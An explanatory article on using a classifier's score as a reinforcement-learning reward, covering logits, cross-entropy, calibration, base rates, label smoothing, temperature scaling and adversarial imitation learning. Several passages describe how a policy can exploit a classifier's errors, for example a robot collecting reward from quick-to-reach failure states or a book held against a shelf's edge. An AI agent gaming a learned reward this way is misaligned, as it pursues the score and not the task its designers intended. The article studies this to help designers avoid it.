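# Using a classifier's output as a reward in reinforcement learning: when it is a probability, what taking the minimum does, and how shaping goes wrong

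## What it means to use a classifier's output as a reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in some environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward is easy to define for a board game, where it can be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, but for many other problems nobody knows how to define it. A common solution is to train a second program, a classifier, to judge what the agent does, and to turn its output into the reward. A classifier used this way is called a discriminator.

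Recent work in both robotics and language modelling uses classifier outputs as rewards. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trains a robot arm on assembly tasks such as inserting memory modules. A classifier maps the robot's observation to a number between 0 and 1, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when that number exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to repair faulty programs, and part of the reward is a second model's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the repair. In both cases the agent maximises the output of another learned model, including that model's errors.

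### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, nowadays usually a neural network. Given a state s, a description of the present situation, it assigns a probability π(a|s) to each available action a, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. The training algorithm does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt from start to finish), in which later rewards count for less:

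G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now contributes 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) gives the example of a reward of 1 at every step forever, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A classifier can score every step, so many small scores can outweigh one large reward at the end.

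The return depends on chance, both in the agent's choices and in the environment, so training aims to maximise the expected return. Santana compares two policies that can each lead to three courses of events, with returns of 5, 10 and −5. The first policy produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives an expected return of 0.5. The second produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which gives 7.5. Training shifts the policy from mixtures like the first towards mixtures like the second by making the actions that preceded high returns more likely. It uses only the numbers, regardless of what someone meant them to measure.

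### Scores, logits and cross-entropy

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, say success and failure. Its neural network first computes a number f that can take any value, the logit. The sigmoid function then squeezes f into the range between 0 and 1:

D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), or equivalently f = log(D/(1 − D))

D is the score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, D/(1 − D), so a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of about 2.2. The cutoff of 0.85 in the robot example corresponds to a logit of about 1.7. The score and the logit carry the same information on different scales. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.09 to the score but 2.4 to the logit, so it matters which one the agent receives as its reward.

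The classifier learns from examples with known labels. For each example, the training procedure computes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log D if the true label is positive and −log(1 − D) if it is negative. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is positive and 2.30 if it is negative, while a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 either way. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. Because confident mistakes produce large losses, a classifier that cannot distinguish positive and negative cases does best with an intermediate score. This is why D can be interpreted as a probability, provided the data and the training meet certain conditions.

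### Why anyone learns the reward

A program that detects success can be hard to write. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, wanted a robot to place a book on a shelf using only images from its camera. A hand-written reward would have to find the book and the shelf in each image, which requires the kind of perception system that learning from images was supposed to make unnecessary. Earlier teams had instead added instruments, such as thermal cameras to track liquids and accelerometers to record the state of a door. Singh and colleagues observe that a person can often judge whether an outcome is a success more easily than write a program to do so, but a training run passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, too many for a person to label. They therefore trained a success classifier, which scores whether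 a state counts as the task completed, on an initial set of example images, and asked the user for only 25 to 75 further labels in each run on the real robot. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, takes the same approach.

Sometimes good behaviour is easier to show than to describe. Automatic tests can check that a repaired program works, but Damani and colleagues found that a model with no other reward tends to rewrite the code from scratch, where human programmers usually change a few lines. Nobody has a formula for a repair that a programmer might have written, but the researchers had 22,000 training examples with human repairs, and they trained a discriminator to tell the human repairs from the model's own. Its score measures expert-likeness, which is how closely the agent's behaviour resembles a demonstrator's.

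A classifier can also supply the reward when the agent has no task. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that starts in the corner of a small world of four rooms. Before each episode, the program draws a label at random, say skill number 7, and gives it to the agent as part of its input. A discriminator with one class per skill then estimates the label from where the agent ended up. The reward for skill identity is the probability that the discriminator gives to the label actually drawn. An agent that maximises this reward learns to end up somewhere different for each label, although nobody has specified a destination.

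### Task reward and intrinsic reward

The usual terms for these differences come from psychology. A task reward, or extrinsic reward, is given for achieving the intended objective, such as getting the book onto the shelf or making the tests pass. An intrinsic reward is one that the learning system computes for itself instead of receiving it from the task. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, adopted the psychologists' idea of behaviour that someone engages in for its own sake. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the contrast with a pupil who works for grades and an infant who waves its arms and hums without a teacher. A typical intrinsic reward for a machine is a bonus for reaching states it has rarely visited.

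Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, approach intrinsic and extrinsic reward from evolution and conclude that they lie on a continuum, with no hard and fast features separating them. Success classifiers are hard to place on it. The network sits inside the learning system, so its reward is intrinsic by origin, but people train it on their own labels so that it can stand in for the task reward. It seems clearer to ask separately where a reward comes from and whether anyone means it to state the objective.

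Li and colleagues draw the arrangement as a diagram with two environments. The external environment is the world in which the agent acts. The internal environment belongs to the same "organism" as the agent and contains a reward model with two parts, a discriminator and a reward function. The discriminator estimates the probability of the correct label, and the reward function converts that probability into the number that trains the policy. The whole circuit runs as follows:

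action → external environment → sensations (and, optionally, human labels) → discriminator → score → reward function → reward → policy → next action

Li and colleagues compare a reward based on a classifier's output to parents' praise of a child. The reward depends on how the child understands the words, so a child who mistakes praise for criticism receives a negative reward. They call reinforcement learning "internally rewarded" when the reward comes from an internal model of this kind, and that model depends on the policy and learns at the same time as it. This definition excludes a classifier that is trained once and then fixed.

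### The loop with two learners

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts frozen reward models with discriminators trained alongside the policy. In conventional training of language models on human preferences, engineers fit the reward model on a static dataset, then freeze it and optimise the policy against it. If they instead retrain a discriminator as the policy changes, the discriminator and the policy each supply part of the other's training signal.

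Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, offer a clear case. They wanted to improve a network that controls a simulated robot arm (the student) using recordings of a better one (the teacher), without being able to ask the teacher anything during training. From the recordings they kept 12,800 snapshots, each consisting of the arm's eight joint positions. Every round of training then goes like this:

1. The student makes 256 attempts at a pick-and-place task, and the program takes ten snapshots of the arm in each.
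2. The current discriminator scores every snapshot. The logit of the score becomes the reward, positive where D is above 0.5 and negative where it is below.
3. The program adds up the rewards of each attempt and compares attempts at the same task. The training algorithm makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.
4. Meanwhile the discriminator trains further with cross-entropy, with the teacher's snapshots as positive examples and those from the student's four latest rounds as negative ones.
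5. The changed student makes new attempts, which yield new snapshots for the changed discriminator to score.

Santana works through one such round with illustrative scores. The discriminator first scores the expert's behaviour 0.9 and the learner's 0.3. The policy then changes, and the learner's new behaviour scores 0.7. After the discriminator trains on this new behaviour, the score for that same behaviour drops to 0.5. On Zhu and Wang's logit scale, the learner's reward goes from −0.85 to +0.85 and then to 0, although the learner's behaviour doesn't change in the last step. The level of the reward is therefore a poor guide to progress. Ideally, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert and scores both 0.5, so a perfect imitation gets a reward of zero on this scale.

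Training can also fail at the start. Li and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which an immature discriminator gives noisy rewards, the policy trained on them gathers uninformative observations, and the discriminator then has little to learn from. An accurate discriminator doesn't guarantee a better policy either. In an early configuration tested by Zhu and Wang, the discriminator's accuracy approached 99.8% within a few steps, but the student succeeded in only 25.4% of test attempts, no better than before training. Their best configuration raised the share of attempts that succeeded at some point from 26.2% to 76.6%, on 256 test attempts and without repeat runs from other random seeds. That is a large gain for a discriminator whose input contains nothing about the objects on the table. Zhu and Wang describe the reward as a measure of likeness to the teacher, not of success at the task.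 Presumably it worked because the teacher, which succeeds in 93.8% of its attempts, rarely moves its arm in that way without getting the object where it belongs.

### Three questions about the score

The score does not have to be a probability if the reward only checks whether it passes a cutoff, such as the robot's 0.85. The classifier then only needs to score successes above the cutoff and failures below it. If the reward uses the size of the score, it also matters whether eight in ten of the cases scored 0.8 are successes. *GLARE* (2026), which applies the method to forecasting social dynamics, cautions that its discriminator's score is not a calibrated measure of quality and is not independent of the policy.

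Designers combine several scores into one reward by multiplying them, adding them or taking the lowest. Damani and colleagues multiply, so a repair that passes the tests gets the discriminator's score, and one that fails gets zero, however human it looks. The choice of method can change which behaviour gets the higher reward. If one behaviour scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two criteria and another scores 0.5 on both, the first has the higher sum (1.1 to 1.0), but the second has the higher product (0.25 to 0.18) and the higher minimum (0.5 to 0.2).

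Adding a classifier's score to a task reward can change the goal. Yuan notes that intrinsic rewards, which are added to the task reward, may change which policy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. Even a small score can be enough. If a task gives a reward of 1 on completion and then ends, an extra 0.2 per step at γ = 0.9 adds up to 2 for an agent that never finishes, which is more than the reward for completing the task.

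## When a classifier trained with cross-entropy outputs a probability

The reason to read a classifier's score as a probability is that the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the score equals the true frequency of positive cases. This result depends on several conditions, and a classifier used as a reward can easily violate at least one.

### The lowest expected loss

Consider a single input, for instance a camera image in which the edge of the shelf hides part of the book. Among all the cases that produce this image, the book stands on the shelf in a fraction η, the true positive rate for this input. If the classifier gives the image a score of q, the loss is −log q in a fraction η of the cases and −log(1 − q) in the rest. The expected loss is therefore

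L(q) = −η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q)

and its slope is

L′(q) = −η/q + (1 − η)/(1 − q) = (q − η)/(q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the sign of the slope depends only on q − η. The loss falls as q rises towards η and grows beyond it, so the minimum is at q = η. With η = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.500 at a score of 0.8, 0.545 at 0.9 and 0.693 at 0.5. At 0.99 it is 0.929, so an overconfident classifier can do worse than one that always outputs 0.5.

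The training data contain only labels of 1 or 0, but over many examples the labels average out to η. The same holds with more than two classes. Suppose that, in the four-room world, skills 3 and 7 always end in the same spot. Half of the episodes that end there carry the label 3 and half the label 7, so the discriminator's expected loss is lowest when it gives each label a probability of 0.5. Li and colleagues write that training on labels drawn this way amounts to assuming that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to identify the label. This assumption seems stronger than necessary, because by the derivation above, sampled labels lead to the right probabilities even where the behaviour doesn't determine the label.

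### Proper scoring rules

A loss function is a proper scoring rule if predicting the true probability minimises its expected value, and a strictly proper one if no other prediction does equally well. The idea comes from assessing forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a forecaster gets the best expected score under a proper rule by announcing the distribution the observations come from. A weather forecaster who expects rain with a probability of 70% has no reason to announce 90% under such a rule.

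Squared error is also strictly proper. For a label y of 1 or 0, the loss is (y − q)² and its expected value is η(1 − q)² + (1 − η)q². The slope of that expected value in q is 2(q − η), which is zero only at q = η. Cross-entropy penalises errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily than squared error does. If the true rate is 0.99 and the classifier outputs 0.999, the expected squared error exceeds its minimum by about 0.00008, while the expected cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by 0.014. The same error raises the logit from 4.6 to 6.9, so a designer who uses the logit as the reward has a reason to prefer cross-entropy.

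Hinge loss, the standard loss for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, lacks the property. It codes the labels as y = +1 and y = −1, allows any number v as output, and equals 1 − yv or zero, whichever is larger. For v between −1 and 1, the expected loss is 1 − (2η − 1)v. This is a straight line in v, so the minimum is at v = 1 if the true rate η is above 0.5 and at v = −1 if it is below. Inputs with true rates of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore both get an output of 1. A sigmoid would turn both outputs into 0.73, and any other function of the output would also give both inputs the same value. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) lists hinge loss as improper even when combined with a function that converts its outputs to the range from 0 to 1.

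### How to measure calibration

Nobody can check directly whether q = η for a particular camera image, because the same image rarely occurs twice. Researchers instead check calibration, which requires only that the scores match the frequencies on average. For example, 80% of the cases that score 0.8 should be positive. The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compute it by grouping predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

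For a success classifier, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between the average score and the share of successes in each group of states with similar scores, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Suppose 600 of 1,000 test states have an average score of 0.95, and 90% of them are successes. The other 400 have an average score of 0.30, and 20% of them are successes. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

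A classifier can have a low ECE and still be miscalibrated, because errors in opposite directions within one bin cancel out. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration for similar reasons. A calibrated score can also be uninformative. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a predictor can be calibrated by always predicting the average. If 30% of states are successes, a classifier that gives every state 0.3 has an ECE of zero, but as a reward it gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another.

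### Classifiers that cannot represent the true rates

The derivation assumed that the best q could be chosen separately for each input. A real classifier uses the same parameters for all inputs, so a change that improves the score of one input also changes the scores of others. If no setting of the parameters produces the true rates everywhere, training can only approximate them. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2019) shows that which approximation is best then depends on the loss function.

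Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single number x as the input. Negative cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1, positive cases between −1 and 3, and both are equally common. The true probability that a case is positive is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve, so it can't reproduce these two steps. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy reaches about 0.81 just below x = 1, where only half of the cases are positive. More data would not help, since this curve is the best fit to the whole distribution. Logistic regression could also output 0.5 for every x, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher cross-entropy.

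To be perfectly calibrated, a classifier must be rich enough that no relabelling of its scores would lower its expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for any strictly proper loss. For example, if 70% of the cases scored 0.9 are positive, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 lowers their average cross-entropy from 0.76 to 0.61. If the frequencies already match the scores, the derivation above shows that no relabelling can lower the loss.

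They also prove an approximate version that allows only gentle adjustments, in which the correction to a score changes by no more than the score itself does. It uses a measure called the smooth calibration error, which avoids bins. For squared error,

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ possible reduction in loss ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

so if no gentle adjustment can reduce the expected loss by more than 0.01, the calibration error is at most 0.1. A similar pair of bounds holds for cross-entropy, with the adjustments applied to the logits. Neural networks can compute such adjustments in one or two extra layers, which logistic regression cannot. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggest that a well-trained deep network should end up nearly calibrated, because training would already have found the easy improvements. They present this last step as a conjecture, and it concerns the expected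 loss on new cases, which training doesn't measure.

### Overfitting and what is known about neural networks

Training lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples. If an image occurs only once in the set and is labelled "success", its loss is lowest at a score of 1, whatever the true probability of success given that image. A network with enough parameters can memorise the labels and give every image that occurs once a score close to 1 or 0.

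Guo and colleagues found signs of this in the image classifiers of 2017. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and measured an ECE of 16.5%. A five-layer network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.9% on the same task, though it was less accurate. Late in the training of a similar 110-layer network, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images rose. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident.

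Later findings are mixed. Błasiok and colleagues argue that newer networks train on so much data that the training loss and the expected loss are nearly equal, which would explain reports of good calibration. But in *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent image models were right more often than their confidence implied, the opposite of the fault found in the 2017 models. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older model. Stronger regularisation in recent training methods, which deliberately discourages confident predictions, may be the cause, although the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

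Overconfidence persists when a large model is trained further on a small dataset. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. It answered 81% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 17%. They plot three training runs, two with image models and one with this language model, in which calibration was best early on and then worsened while accuracy rose only slightly. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) cite earlier work reporting that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning may worsen their calibration.

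None of these measurements cover discriminators that supply rewards. But a success classifier trained on a few dozen labels, or a discriminator trained on the same 12,800 teacher snapshots in every round, seems closer to the small-dataset case than to a model trained on a large part of the web. Treating its scores as probabilities would be unwise without testing them on held-out examples.

### What the labels record

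In the derivation, η is the rate at which the label is 1, which equals the rate of success only if the labels are correct. Suppose annotators overlook one success in ten and never mistake a failure for a success. A state that is certain to be a success is then labeled 1 only 90% of the time, and the classifier with the lowest expected loss scores it 0.9. If annotators also mark one failure in ten as a success, a state that is certain to be a failure scores 0.1. Both scores are calibrated with respect to the labels, but the true probabilities of success are 1 and 0.

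The probability a classifier learns also depends on how disagreements between labelers are resolved. Suppose 70% of people would call certain states a success, and each state is labeled by the majority vote of three people. The majority says "success" with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so the classifier learns to output about 0.78 rather than 0.7. With more voters, this probability moves closer to 1. Whether this is an error depends on whether the designer wants the score to mean the share of people who would approve or the probability that a panel's majority would. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods for repairing calibration have the same limitation, because they align confidence with a single label per case. A calibration test that uses the same majority labels would not detect the difference.

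The label may also refer to something other than success. Even a perfectly accurate score from Zhu and Wang's discriminator would only be the probability that a snapshot came from the teacher.

### Base rates

A classifier that judges whether a state is a success implicitly combines two kinds of evidence: what the state looks like, and how common successes are in the training data. Bayes' rule separates them when written in odds:

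odds of success given the observation = base-rate odds × density ratio

The density ratio is how much more likely the observation is among successes than among failures. On balanced data, with as many successes as failures, the base-rate odds are 1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the density ratio is 9. If only 1% of the states the agent encounters are successes, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99, and the odds for the same observation become 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083.

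Suppose 100 of 10,000 states are successes and 9,900 are failures, and the observation occurs in 9% of successes and 1% of failures, a likelihood ratio of 9. The observation then occurs in 9 successes and 99 failures, so the probability of success given the observation is 9/108, or 8.3%.

The correction subtracts log 99, about 4.6, from the logit of every score. This preserves the order of the states but changes the probability of success that a cutoff corresponds to. Under the same assumptions, a score of 0.85 corresponds to a success probability of about 5%, and a designer who wants to be 85% sure of success has to set the cutoff at 0.998. A robot that receives a reward of 1 for each score above 0.85 would mostly receive it for failures.

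In reinforcement learning, the base rate also changes as the policy improves. The observation in this example indicates success with probability 0.5 when 10% of the visited states are successes, and with probability 0.9 when half of them are. A fixed classifier outputs 0.9 in both cases. The designer can update the correction during training, but this requires an estimate of the current success rate, which is often unknown because the task uses a classifier precisely when success is hard to measure directly. The correction also assumes that only the proportions of successes and failures change, not what they look like, which is false if the policy finds new ways to fail.

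### Inputs from outside the training distribution

Each input affects the expected loss in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data. An input that never occurs there has no effect, so the classifier can give it any score and still minimize the loss. The score it gives depends on how it extrapolates from other inputs, which matters later for states the classifier has not seen. Calibration can also get worse when inputs differ much less from the training data. Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and found an ECE of 6.5% on test questions from the same set and 25.4% on common-sense questions from another collection.

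Hekler and colleagues tested image models on a second test set that other researchers had assembled for the same categories. The ECE of the older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points, whereas that of the recent models fell by 2.2 to 3.7. The recent models' confidence had been too low on familiar images, and the new images lowered accuracy relative to confidence, which partly corrected the error. The fall therefore does not mean that the recent models detected that the new images were unfamiliar.

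As a policy trains, its actions change the distribution of states that the classifier scores. After 1,000 updates, the policy may visit states that were rare or absent in the classifier's training data, even if the camera, room and task are unchanged.

### Label smoothing and temperature scaling

Two common techniques change the scores directly. Label smoothing replaces the training targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values, 1 − ε and ε. Zhu and Wang use ε = 0.1, so the discriminator's target is 0.9 for the teacher's snapshots and 0.1 for the student's. The derivation still applies, but the average target for an input is now η(1 − ε) + (1 − η)ε, and the score with the lowest expected loss becomes

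q = ε + (1 − 2ε)η

With ε = 0.1, a perfectly trained discriminator outputs 0.9 when the true rate is 1, 0.74 when it is 0.8, and 0.5 when it is 0.5. Someone who knows ε can recover the true rate η from the score q as η = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Smoothing also limits a logit reward, because an ideal score between 0.1 and 0.9 has a logit between −2.2 and 2.2.

Real classifiers are often overconfident, so the distortion from label smoothing may offset that error, but the evidence is mixed. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with an image classifier, label smoothing reduced the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 9.2% to 4.0% but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 3.4% to 3.7%. For Llama3-8B on the difficult science questions, it lowered the ECE only slightly, from 17.2% to 15.2%. Less extreme scores also don't necessarily make a better reward. When Zhu and Wang added smoothing to an early configuration and trained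 the discriminator less, its accuracy stayed between 70% and 80%, but the student's success rate remained at about 26%.

Temperature scaling is applied after training and divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the sigmoid. At T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, and 0.5 stays the same. T is usually chosen to minimise cross-entropy on a fresh set of labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro give the standard explanation for why the loss that produced the miscalibration can also repair it, which is that a single parameter is unlikely to overfit where millions of them did. They add that theoretical work on large models suggests a more complex picture.

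The method is often effective on data like those used to fit T. It reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of ConvNeXt from 9.4% to 1.6%. But Hekler and colleagues found that on heavily corrupted images it increased the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 3.4 percentage points. It also cannot correct a wrong base rate, because that requires adding a constant to the logit, and dividing by T leaves a logit of zero at zero. An older method, Platt scaling, fits both a multiplier and a constant.

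Fitting the temperature T can fail when there are few labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the classifier makes no mistakes on those examples, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which drives every score towards 0 or 1. A classifier that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 examples. One remedy they describe is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that fitting can never make the classifier more confident.

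Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose the reward is the score of the final state. One policy ends in a state with a score of 0.99 half of the time and in one with a score of 0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.545. Another always ends in a state with a score of 0.6, so it is better. At T = 2, the first policy's average becomes 0.58 and the second's becomes 0.55, so the first is now better. Calibration therefore matters when the reward uses the size of the score, even if the classifier ranks every state correctly.

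### A calibrated score for a policy that always fails

Suppose a success classifier gives a score of 0.9 to each of 100 states, 90 of which are successes. The score is calibrated on data in which all 100 states occur equally often. But a policy that visits only the 10 failures receives a reward of 0.9 each time and never succeeds.

Training can easily favour such a policy. Suppose the agent receives the classifier's output of 0.9 as a reward once, on arrival, and the discount factor is also 0.9. If the nearest success is five steps away and the nearest of the 10 failures is two steps away, the success is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁵ = 0.53 and the failure is worth 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73. The classifier's average accuracy does not affect this calculation. Failures are often quicker to reach than successes; for example, putting a book in front of the shelf takes less work than putting it on the shelf.

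Temperature scaling would not help, and neither would any other method that adjusts the score using only the score, because all 100 states would still receive the same number. The classifier has to distinguish the states from one another. If it met the derivation's stronger condition, q = η for every input, it would give the 90 successes a score of 1 and the 10 failures a score of 0, and the policy would gain nothing by choosing the failures. Calibration is a weaker condition, and it holds only for the mixture of states used to measure it. On the states this policy visits, the score differs from the frequency of success by 0.9.

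Labeling a few of the states the policy visits can reveal that gap, which a test on the original data cannot do. If 90% of the visited states really were successes, three states drawn independently would all be failures only 1 time in 1,000.

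## Which event the probability is about

A classifier's score can be the correct probability of one event while the designer cares about another. The discriminators described so far estimate the probability that a state is a success, that behaviour came from an expert, or that the agent was performing a particular skill. Even if every score equalled the true probability, with none of the errors in the last section, the agent could still earn a high reward without doing what the designer wanted, because it only has to make the scored event probable.

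### Success

An ideal success classifier outputs P(success | state), which in practice is the probability that the person who labelled such states would call this one a success. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, points out that ordinary recognition systems already imitate people in this way, since object recognition copies human labellers and voice transcription copies human transcribers. The random labelling errors in the last section made the scores less extreme but kept the states in the right order, whereas systematic errors can destroy that order. If the labeller cannot tell from the photographs whether a book is standing on the shelf or the gripper is holding it against the shelf's front edge, both states get the label "success" and the ideal classifier scores both 1, which more labels of the same photographs would not fix.

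The label also refers to a particular time. If it records whether the book is on the shelf now, a book one centimetre above the shelf scores 0, the same as a book on the floor. A designer who wants the probability of eventual success has to label states by how their episodes ended, and that probability depends on the policy. If the current policy fails half the time from one centimetre above the shelf, the correct score there is 0.5, and it rises as the policy improves.

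### Origin

Zhu and Wang's loop, in which the student and the discriminator train against each other, is an example of adversarial imitation learning. The method comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce images and another to estimate the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the first network.

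Let p(x) be the density with which the expert produces a behaviour x, and q(x) the density with which the policy produces it. (In the last section q stood for the score; here the score is D.) The discriminator trains on equal numbers of samples from each, and minimising its cross-entropy means maximising

V = ∫ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

An ideal discriminator can choose D(x) separately for every x, so it is enough to maximise the expression in brackets. Its slope in D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when p(1 − D) = qD, positive below that point and negative above it. The maximum is therefore at

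D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

Bayes' rule gives the same result, because on balanced data the odds D/(1 − D) equal the density ratio p/q. A score of 0.8 means the expert produces this behaviour four times as often as the policy does, whether or not the behaviour is good.

The formula assumes that half the samples come from the expert and half from the policy. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) gives this equal mixture as part of the discriminator's loss. If a share α of the samples comes from the expert, the ideal score is αp/(αp + (1 − α)q). With three expert samples for every policy sample, a perfect imitation would score 0.75.

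Suppose an expert picks up a mug by the handle in 90% of attempts and by the rim in 10%, and both grips work equally well. An untrained policy uses the handle in 30% of attempts and the rim in 30%, and knocks the mug over in 40%. The ideal discriminator scores the handle 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, the rim 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 and the knocked-over mug 0. The rim grip gets a third of the handle's score only because the policy uses it more often than the expert does. If the policy improves to 60% handle and 40% rim, the scores fall to 0.6 and 0.2, even though the policy no longer knocks the mug over. Once the policy uses the two grips in the expert's proportions, both score 0.5.

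Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator, V is lowest if and only if p = q. At that point D is 1/2 everywhere and V = −log 4, or about −1.39. In the mug example, V exceeds this minimum by 0.49 for the untrained policy and by 0.13 for the improved one. The proof assumes that the generating network can produce any distribution, which is false in the cases below where the agent cannot do what the expert does.

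### Matching everything the expert does

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied this method to behaviour. Their discriminator scores pairs of a state s and an action a, and the distribution it compares is the occupancy measure, the discounted number of times that a policy reaches s and takes a:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Multiplying by 1 − γ, as *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) does, turns these counts into probabilities that add up to 1. The policy π and the discriminator D then play a game with the objective

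minimise over π, maximise over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

Ho and Ermon swap the labels, so their D is the probability that the pair came from the policy, and the policy minimises log D as a cost. H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets the weight of that randomness in the objective. With an ideal discriminator, the first two terms together equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the amount by which V exceeded its minimum in the mug example. The divergence is zero only if the measures are identical. Because every occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, an agent that reaches zero has the same policy as the expert. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on imitation among several agents, still states the objective in this form.

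In Ho and Ermon's experiments, copying the expert was also a good way to do the task. They trained experts by ordinary reinforcement learning on nine simulated control tasks, recorded some of the experts' behaviour, and trained new policies from the recordings alone. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, the new policies performed as well as the expert with every amount of data Ho and Ermon tried. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, never got above 60% of the expert's performance on that task. The discriminator had no access to the task's own measure of performance, but its score was a useful substitute because the experts were good and the learner, which controlled the same simulated body, could do whatever they did.

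A score of 1/2 everywhere contains no information about what the expert prefers. Finn and colleagues describe a way to keep that information. If a program can compute the policy's density q, the network only has to estimate the expert's density for a whole trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. They write this estimate as exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c is a learned cost and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best c does not depend on the policy, so it remains informative after the policy has caught up, but it measures how often the expert takes a trajectory. If the expert takes one route nine times as often as another, their costs differ by log 9, or about 2.2. The theory behind the method treats this as a difference in quality by assuming that the expert chooses worse trajectories exponentially less often. An expert who takes one of two equally good routes nine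 times as often out of habit would produce the same costs.

### Skill identity

For an agent that learns skills without a task, as in the four-room world, the event is that a particular skill z produced the behaviour. If all skills are equally likely, the ideal discriminator outputs

P(z | s) = p(s | z) / Σ p(s | z′)

where p(s | z) is how often skill z leads to state s and the sum runs over all skills z′. With two skills this is p/(p + q) again, but training pushes the score in the other direction. An imitating policy lowers the discriminator's accuracy. A policy that learns skills raises it, so Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call the arrangement a cooperative game. The score of the true skill rises towards 1 instead of settling at 1/2.

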